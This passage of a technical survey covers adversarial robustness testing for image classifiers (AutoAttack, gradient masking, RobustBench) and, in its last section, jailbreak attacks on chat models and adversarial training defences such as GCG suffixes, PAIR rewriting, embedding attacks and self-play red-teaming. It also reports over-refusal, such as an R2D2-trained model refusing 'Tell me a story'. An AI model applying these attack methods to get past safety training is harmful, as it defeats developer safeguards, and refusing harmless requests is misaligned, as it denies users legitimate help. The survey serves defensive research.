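More steps bring similarly diminishing returns. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, the best checkpoint from five-step BETA training had 41.44% accuracy under the strongest of five test attacks. Training with ten steps added 2.9 points, and twenty steps added only about one more. Clean accuracy fell by about five points between five and twenty steps. Each step is 2/255 and the box of allowed perturbations is 16/255 wide, so five steps cannot cross it but ten can. Some of the 2.9-point gain may therefore come from reaching more of the box, not from searching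 it more carefully. For ordinary PGD, Mianjy and Arora found no benefit beyond 16 steps at this perturbation budget.

In these tests, a larger network improves robustness less than the extra PGD steps do. With PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, moving from PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 raises AutoAttack accuracy by one point and clean accuracy by four. Extra data can help much more. In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 experiments, adding 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by more than seven points with the same kind of attack, while changing the attack's loss had a much smaller effect.

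Leaderboard scores combine all these effects. A WideResNet-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained with generated images and published in 2021 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.44%. The network of the same design that Teymourian and colleagues trained with PGD-10 reaches 47.17%. The 16-point gap is far larger than any gain from additional attack steps on CIFAR-10, but the two training procedures differ in too many ways to attribute it to the generated images alone.

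## How robustness at a fixed budget is measured

Many comparisons between training attacks are decided by one or two points of robust accuracy, so the attack used for testing matters as much as the one used for training. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss changes that would make the network misclassify an image. Adding a second attack, and counting an image as robust only if both fail, can tighten the bound but never loosen it. The best tests agree to within a few tenths of a point on average for conventional networks at the usual $L_\infty$ budgets, but a PGD test can overstate robust accuracy by more than 60 points on unusual defences.

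### How published defences fell

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later attacks showed to be ineffective. Researchers now rarely consider breaking a single defence a contribution, so attack papers usually break several and look for a common fault.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found gradient masking in seven of them. Some of these defences contained an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding the colour values. The researchers ran the real operation when computing the output but used a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient, for example by pretending that rounding left its input unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient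 changed from run to run. For these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many runs.

Researchers proposing new defences then began to adapt their test attacks to those defences. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen defences whose creators had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that such adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

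Similar failures still occur. Talluri recounts that in 2025 researchers broke diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to remove the attacker's change before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and had sampled its randomness too few times.

AI agents have since automated part of the work. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These rates are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

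### Signs of gradient masking

True robust accuracy obeys a few rules on any network. If a test result breaks one of them, the attack has missed harmful changes.

Accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, though the FGSM-trained network in *SORA* appeared to break this rule. Accuracy must also eventually fall to chance. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the network can give only one label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so at most 10% of its images can be robust at that budget.

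A network's gradients are misleading if random search, or adversarial images made on a different network, fool it more often than PGD does. Running PGD with more steps and restarts is another check. Accuracy should change little once the attack has converged, so a large drop means the original test stopped too early.

A network can pass all these checks even when the attack has missed harmful changes, so testers also adapt the attack to the defence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) does this for a new defence that compares each image with class averages computed partly from the current batch of images. The calculation picks a single most likely class, so a tiny change to the input can make the result jump, and Wang warns that ordinary gradient attacks would give a false sense of security. The proposed test therefore also attacks several smoother substitute networks, including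 the original classifier without the new part, and uses the resulting images against the defence.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give every defence the same strong test with nothing to tune. The standard version runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD, or APGD, raises the cross-entropy.
2. APGD runs again on a loss called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, aiming at the nine likeliest wrong classes one at a time.
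3. Fast adaptive boundary, or FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified point. It approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, moves to that surface, and pulls the result back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the point it finds lies within the budget.
4. Square uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error, and repeats this up to 5,000 times with squares that gradually shrink.

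Each of the four attacks runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, so the amount of computation depends on the network, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows. Attacking one CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 67.8% took an average of 6,687 forward and backward passes per image, while attacking another with 0% took 192. These averages imply that an image that survives all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 passes.

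#### The step size of Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. If the step is too large, the attack jumps back and forth over a peak, and if it is too small, the attack may not get far enough. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the box, and halves them when progress stalls. Each move also combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

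In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss has risen in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, APGD returns to the best point it has found. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps have size 16/255. If the loss rises in only 16 of the first 22 steps (73%), APGD continues from the best point with steps of 8/255. It checks its progress more often as the run goes on, so it explores widely at first and then refines what it has found.

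#### The DLR loss

The DLR loss is Croce and Hein's remedy for the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy on confident networks:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the true class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive when the predicted label is wrong and negative when it is right.

Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is the true one. The DLR loss is $-2/4=-0.5$ and the cross-entropy is 0.14. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any predicted label and leaves the DLR loss at −0.5, but the cross-entropy falls to about $e^{-200}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

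The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified input and the attack would have no gradient to follow. The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class in the numerator with the chosen wrong class, and replaces $z_{(3)}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores, so it needs at least four classes.

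#### How much stronger the test is

Talluri writes that Croce and Hein tested over 50 published defences with AutoAttack and, in all but one case, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points.

The gap is smaller for conventional adversarially trained networks but still matters. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares AutoAttack with 100-step PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255. Across eleven networks, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One network falls from 48.4% under PGD to 42.4% under AutoAttack, and another falls from 46.0% to 43.1%. The first network therefore has a clear lead under PGD but trails by seven images under AutoAttack.

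APGD does well even among newer attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks. APGD was one of only four that consistently came close to the best result. Some of the others crashed or handled labels incorrectly, so a high robust accuracy can also come from a bug in the attack's code.

### A network that resists PGD but not AutoAttack

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, sometimes at random, and gets a reward only if the label is correct. The table compares a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way with one trained in the ordinary way, both without adversarial training.

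| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| $L_2$ PGD, budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| $L_\infty$ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| $L_\infty$ PGD, budget 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| AutoAttack, after the first part | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| AutoAttack, after all four parts | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| $L_2$ PGD images made on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

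In the $L_2$ PGD test, reinforcement learning appears to add more than 50 points of robustness. Under AutoAttack the advantage is 0.4 points.

Several of the warning signs are present. The $L_2$ budget of 7.0 is 14 times the usual one for CIFAR-10, yet the network seems to resist attack on more than half of the images. Quadrupling the budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers its accuracy under PGD only from 71.17% to 69.05%. Adversarial images made against the ordinary network also fool this one far more often than images made against it directly.

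The published figures show that most of the reported $L_2$ robustness is not real. A change within the $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 has an $L_2$ length of at most 3.48, so an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 3.5 could use it. If both tests used the same trained network, its true accuracy at that $L_2$ budget is at most the 4.18% measured in the $L_\infty$ test, and the 65.52% measured with $L_2$ PGD is too high by at least 61 points. This argument does not rely on the AutoAttack figures, which are reported with a budget of 7.0 but no stated norm.

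Zou and colleagues' measurements help explain why PGD has difficulty with the network trained by reinforcement learning. On the ordinary network, successive PGD gradients point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity is about −0.2, so each step tends to undo part of the one before. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmful changes remain and that reinforcement learning only makes them harder to find. They still call the difficulty for PGD a practical benefit, but that benefit is small if an attacker can train an ordinary network on the same data and reuse the attacks found on it.

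Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gives 32.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after all four parts of AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the lead is only about one point. However, reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 epochs and ordinary training for 100, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

### RobustBench and its rules

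RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and makes many of them available for download. Its usual $L_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its $L_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

A fixed test is informative about only some kinds of defence, so RobustBench restricts which ones it accepts. A network's gradients must generally be non-zero, its output must not involve randomness, and it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. These rules exclude many defences that would hinder gradient attacks without making the network more robust. Some of the excluded defences might be robust, but AutoAttack would not test them reliably.

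The leaderboard also marks entries on which AutoAttack may be unreliable, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit adapted attacks. It lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated next to the AutoAttack score.

MeanSparse shows why the extra column matters. After adversarial training, this method adds an operation to the network that replaces internal values close to their average with the average. The operation's output is constant over that range, so it blocks the gradient. The adapted attack, APGD with BPDA, gets around this. The table combines the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

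| Dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack alone suggests gains of 1.6 and 2.1 points. Under the adapted attack, both networks score slightly below the originals.

### Generated images, scale and a possible ceiling

In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. On CIFAR-100, a 2023 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues led with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. ImageNet scores are hard to compare with these because the ImageNet budget is half as large. The best of the eleven ImageNet networks above, which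 do not include the leaders, has a clean accuracy of 75.0% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.6%.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from extra training images and larger networks. The table draws on the leaderboard, an older copy of it and RobustBench's documentation. In each network's name, the first number is its depth and the second is its width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | AutoAttack accuracy |
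|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated | 63.44% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The two 2021 networks, by Gowal and colleagues, used the same number of generated images, and the larger one scores 2.7 points higher. Wang, Pang and colleagues then used a better image generator, and their smaller network beat both of the 2021 networks with a fifth as many images. The quality of the generated images therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the training procedures may differ in other ways.

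Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated images. They found that earlier leading methods used more computation than they needed for the robustness they reached. Better choices of network size and data helped them raise the robustness record by about three points.

Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much anyone scales up. To see why, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said.

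If that estimate is right, about 16 of the 26 points between the current record and a perfect score could still be gained, and the rest are lost to images that the attack has made invalid. The estimate comes from a small study of one network's failures, so the exact figure is uncertain. It is still evidence against the assumption that zero robust error is attainable on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If that assumption held, minimising the worst-case cross-entropy would be guaranteed to minimise robust error too.

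### How to read a score

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and another sample of 10,000 would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0046$$

or about 0.46 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either way. With 1,000 images, as in the ImageNet comparison above, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

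This uncertainty does not apply in the same way when two attacks test one network on the same images. If one attack leaves an accuracy of 70.00% and the other 69.91%, the second fooled the network on nine more images. Each success proves that the network can be fooled on that image, so the lower figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy on this test set. Gaps of this size are typical between good attacks, such as BETA and AutoAttack, and are weak evidence of which attack is stronger in general.

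When two networks are tested on the same images, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how many images they disagree on, meaning that one network fails and the other doesn't. Suppose one scores 70.0% and the other 70.9% on 10,000 images, a difference of 90 images. If they disagree on 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 percentage points, and the lead is probably real. If they disagree on 4,000, the standard error is about 0.63 points, and the lead could be chance. Published tables rarely give the number of disagreements.

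The score also varies between training runs, as Gowal and colleagues found when they trained ten networks identically. A half-point gain in a single run is therefore weak evidence for a new training method. A larger test set would not remove this variation or correct for harmful input changes that every attack misses.

### Measuring robustness at every budget

Scionis and colleagues argue that testing at a single budget leaves out too much. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest harmful change to each image instead of any harmful change within a fixed budget. If the smallest change an attack finds has size 5/255, the image counts as robust at every budget below 5/255 and as vulnerable at 5/255 and above. The sizes found for all the images therefore give a curve of robust accuracy against budget.

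Suppose the distances for five images are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 8/255, 40% at 10/255, and zero at 20/255 and above. The area under the curve is the average distance, 9.6/255. Like any attack result, the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

#### The attack frontier

To judge an attack, Scionis and colleagues run a large pool of minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image. These distances give a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, called the attack frontier. An attack's optimality score compares the area between its own curve and the horizontal line at clean accuracy with the same area for the frontier. A score of 100% means the two curves coincide.

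The pool contains seven kinds of attack, with random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. Running the whole pool takes too long for routine use, so a greedy procedure picks a smaller ensemble. It repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack would improve the average score most per additional pass, and stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes.

The researchers built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. In the last column, a positive number means the ensemble found more failures than AutoAttack.

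| Norm | Matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matches or beats it at the usual budget | Average difference at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | +0.6 points |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | +1.5 points |
| $L_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The $L_2$ result matters most to anyone who relies on AutoAttack. At an $L_2$ budget of 3.0, one ImageNet network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 networks, AutoAttack was much closer to the best known result.

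The whole-curve comparison probably favors the ensembles slightly. Each AutoAttack run gives only one point on the curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens as it falls, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. On $L_\infty$ the two methods' scores often differ by only a few tenths of a point, so this error could affect the count of 10 out of 13.

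The ensembles also contain only gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues say that defences with masked gradients would not get a reliable score. AutoAttack includes the Square attack for such cases, although Square alone did not expose the full weakness of every defence described above.

#### Rankings that change with the budget and the norm

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks at many budgets. Under $L_2$ attacks, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under $L_\infty$ attacks, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places.

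As an alternative, they score each defence by the area under its whole curve, as a share of the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best network in the pool on every image. The gap between two ImageNet networks depends heavily on which measure is used. At the usual budget of 4/255, one had an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.9% and the other 45.2%, but their whole-curve scores were 75.0% and 74.1%. The second network was the stronger one at larger budgets.

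Changing the norm can reorder the networks even more. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, ranked first under that norm and 16th under $L_2$. A network trained against $L_1$ attacks ranked first under $L_1$ and 16th under $L_\infty$. Talluri cites an earlier benchmark of 16 networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. A leaderboard score at 8/255 is therefore a poor guide to robustness against other kinds of change.

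### The case for keeping one budget

A fixed budget sets in advance what the attacker may do. Adversarial training usually targets a particular budget, and a certificate applies to a particular budget, so testing at that budget shows whether the method achieved its aim. Using the same budget also makes results comparable over time. For example, the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.53% to 73.71% is meaningful only because all the results used a budget of 8/255.

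A score based on the whole curve gives weight to budgets that may not matter. Scionis and colleagues measure the area up to the point where no defence in the pool resists attack on any image, so part of the score comes from changes well above the usual budget. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right, some CIFAR-10 images already lose their meaning at 8/255. The score also depends on which other defences are in the pool, so adding a strong new network can lower the scores of the rest.

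Under $L_\infty$ attacks, the number of rank changes also overstates the evidence that rankings are unstable. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks swap order above the usual budget. Most of the other changes presumably happen at small budgets, where clean accuracy matters more. At the usual $L_\infty$ budget, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger on average than even the largest ensemble.

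A fixed budget is therefore still the better basis for a leaderboard, at least for $L_\infty$ attacks, but the curve is more useful for checking the defence and the test itself. Even before anyone ran AutoAttack, a curve that stayed high as the budget grew would have shown that the PGD test of the reinforcement-learning network was weak.

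## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training makes many known jailbreaks fail. For images, a short gradient search finds most of the failures that stronger tests find, but this doesn't carry over to text. Gradient search over words is slow and unreliable, so a model can resist it and still be easy to jailbreak.

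### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are no intermediate values between two tokens, so an attacker cannot take a small step along a gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attacker also has about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens to choose from.

There is no agreed limit on how much an attack on a language model may change the input. A jailbreak can add a string of nonsense or rewrite the whole request, as long as the request keeps its harmful purpose.

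Failure is also harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. Whether a reply counts as a failure depends on what it says, and researchers usually have another language model judge this. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that, for some attacks, most of the replies their automatic judge counted as harmful may have been false positives.

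Attacks used in training usually raise the probability of one harmful reply chosen in advance. This objective is a surrogate loss with a familiar weakness, since the model may give a different harmful reply while the chosen one stays improbable.

### The cost of attacking with real text

R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains a model on suffixes found by GCG, which uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and then tests them on the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single full GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2 uses a shorter search and does not update its attacks at every training step, but it still needs 2,570 forward and backward passes per attack and about 166 million for the whole training run.

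Xhonneux and colleagues use 20 passes for each of their own attacks, and they put the saving in passes over a whole run at a factor of at least 299. The saving in computing time may be smaller, because pass counts don't reflect how well hardware can run the passes in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues' related method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

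### Attacks on embeddings and hidden activations

The cheaper attacks rely on the fact that a model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Embeddings can change gradually, so PGD works on them. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, $\hat y$ a harmful reply and $y$ a refusal. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

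where the limit applies to each token's change $\delta_i$ separately. In Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, one training step works as follows:

1. Run ten gradient steps that make the harmful reply more probable, keeping every $\delta_i$ within the budget.
2. Update the weights to make the refusal more probable and the harmful reply less probable on the altered embeddings.
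3. Train on ordinary requests as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

The budget is 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The attacker's loss differs from the defender's because it omits the probability of the refusal. As with BETA, Danskin's theorem therefore does not justify the weight update. Xhonneux and colleagues leave a separate attack on the refusal to future work.

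Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues change the hidden activations of only the request's tokens, at four layers, each with its own $L_2$ budget. They expect changing deeper layers to work better because those layers represent more abstract features of the text.

### From altered embeddings to real prompts

Robustness to embedding attacks does not guarantee robustness to text attacks. Most points in the allowed region match no real token, and an adversarial suffix adds tokens instead of changing the embeddings of existing ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes embedding attacks as considerably more powerful than text attacks, but they can still miss failures that text attacks find.

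In their first experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT improved average robustness to text attacks on every model they tried. The same fine-tuning without an attack gave no gain, though they tested this on only one model, with a variant of CAT. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG, but the published p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test gives for only four data points, all versions of one model.

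In a small test on language models, training on one-step attacks gave about as much robustness as training on ten-step attacks. Single-step training often fails for images, and this test does not rule out the same failure in language models.

*MixAT* (2025) tested these methods against a wider range of attacks. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

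| Training attack | Rewriting (PAIR) | Suffix (GCG) | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten requests | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings of rewritten requests (*MixAT*) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| *MixAT* with suffixes added | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

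At least one kind of attack still worked often against each of the three single-attack methods. R2D2, for example, stopped every GCG suffix, but another attack, which rewrites the request, succeeded on 65% of requests. *MixAT* first rewrites a request and then searches the region around the rewritten version's embeddings. For text, training on varied attacks seems to matter more than searching thoroughly with each one.

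Some of the measured robustness is also just a greater tendency to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. It had learned to refuse commands phrased like its training data.

Results vary a lot between tests. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to the R2D2 model and 10% of requests to the CAT version of Zephyr-7B. *MixAT* reports almost the reverse, 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the CAT model. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests, and an attack with a true success rate of about 7% could fail on all 40.

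### A theory of why embedding attacks help

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical explanation of why training on embedding attacks helps. It analyzes a simplified transformer that reads example inputs with their answers and predicts the answer for a new input. The training attacks alter the embeddings, while the test attack alters the original inputs. The paper proves an upper bound on the error under the test attack, and this bound falls as the training attacks are allowed to change the embeddings more.

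The embedding matrix links attacks on the input to attacks on the embedding. If it stretches every change by at most a factor of 3, an input change of length 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.3, which an embedding budget of 0.3 would cover. The bound is better for matrices that stretch no direction too much or too little. Fu and Wang added a training penalty that encourages such matrices, and it gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness in tests on six real models.

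The theory deals with inputs that are continuous numbers rather than tokens, so it leaves out the main difficulty with text. A falling upper bound on the error also does not prove that the error itself falls.

According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes quadratically longer. If this holds, a model can be trained on much shorter attacks than those it needs to resist.

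### Computing the attack on a pruned copy

Even continuous attacks take up much of the training time. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. They reduce this computation by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model. They study language models used as two-class classifiers, for example to detect spam, so a successful attack is as easy to define as it is for images.

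Their training objective adds the loss under attack to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\tilde H}\ \ell\big(f(x;\tilde H),y\big)$$

Here $\tilde H$ is an allowed replacement for the hidden activations at one layer. The method has two parts:

- **The defence** freezes the original model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. It corrects a window of tokens at the end of the input. Correcting only the last token fails because later layers pass on changes made to earlier tokens.
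- **The attack** runs PGD on a copy of the model without 25% of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks. The full model then trains on the altered activations that PGD finds.

To choose which neurons to remove, He and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. They add up the absolute values of these products over some clean training examples and remove the neurons with the lowest totals.

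#### The theorem

At each PGD step $s$, let $G_s$ be the extra loss the full model's gradient would have gained over the pruned copy's gradient, starting from the same point. Let $a_{s,j}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ and $r_{s,j}$ the gradient with respect to it. For $K$ steps of size $\eta$, the theorem states that

$$\sum_{s=1}^{K}G_s\;\le\;C\eta\sum_{s=1}^{K}M_s+o(K\eta),\qquad M_s=\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{removed}}|a_{s,j}\,r_{s,j}|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

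The last term becomes negligible for small steps. If four neurons have products of 4, 2, 1 and 1, removing one of the weakest gives $M_s^2=1$, while removing one at random gives an average $M_s^2$ of 5.5. By this bound, the scoring rule is therefore better than random pruning.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- Every removed neuron must have an activation of at least some $m_0>0$ in size, and $C$ grows in proportion to $1/m_0$.
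- Removing neurons must delete their part of the gradient and leave the rest unchanged. In a real network, it also changes the values in later layers.
- The loss of progress from taking steps in the wrong direction must be at most a constant times the error in the gradient. This always holds for sign steps, but the constant may be large when the attack changes many values.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because the method tends to remove neurons with small activations. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.001 and a gradient of 5 has a product of 0.005, while one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.1 has a product of 0.1. The rule would remove the first neuron, although that deletes 50 times as much of the gradient as removing the second.

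The theorem also compares single steps from shared starting points, so it does not bound the difference between the final losses of two complete attacks. It does not show how close the full model's own PGD comes to the worst case, and it does not cover attacks with real tokens. The bound uses products measured during the attack, but the method chooses neurons from clean examples.

#### Savings and robustness

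Averaged over three models, the complete method uses 29.6% less computation per training step than full latent training, with reductions ranging from 16% to 41%. Measured time per step falls by 13% to 32%. The table shows how often GCG suffixes succeeded.

| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | Full latent training | Low-rank defence, pruned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 2% | 15% |
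| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 11% | 29% | 8% |
| Password checks, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 4% | 88% | 52% |

On film reviews, the method that needs less compute loses some robustness. With Pythia, pruning alone raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 33% when it removed 25% of the neurons, and to 89% when it removed half. Removing a random 25% raised it to 95%, so the rule for scoring neurons clearly matters.

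The password task is the clearest evidence that continuous attacks can be a poor substitute for text attacks. The inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, and the attacker adds ten more. Full latent training barely helps, while R2D2, which trains on suffixes made of real tokens, almost eliminates the problem.

These tests used a short version of GCG, so the true attack success rates may be higher. On the Qwen model, random suffixes succeeded more often than GCG against the defence that needs less compute, 38% against 26%. When random attacks beat gradient-based ones on image classifiers, it is a sign that the gradients may be misleading. He et al. suspect that random suffixes exploit a bias towards one class, and they leave testing attacks adapted to their defence for future work.

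### Training attacker and defender together

Another approach uses a language model as the attacker and trains it alongside the defender. The attacker rewrites requests in ordinary language, so it needs no gradient with respect to the input. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles in a zero-sum game. An attacker trained against a fixed defender converged on a few repeated themes, while the paper's method, Self-RedTeam, produced more varied attacks.

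Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of the game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns a reward of zero and that any reply with a reward of at least zero is safe. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt gave it less than zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The theorem therefore requires an attacker that could find any such prompt, and it counts a reply as safe based on the reward model's score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

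In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue that the attacker's objective should not be the exact opposite of the defender's, as Robey and colleagues do for images. If it is, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker and defender are separate models, and the attacker wins when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

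*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that zero-sum rewards keep training stable and stop both sides' scores from rising together. The gibberish problem also depends on the reward rules. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, gibberish that the judge counts as neither harmful nor a refusal earns the defender full marks on a harmless request. On a harmful request, it earns less than a refusal but more than a harmful answer.

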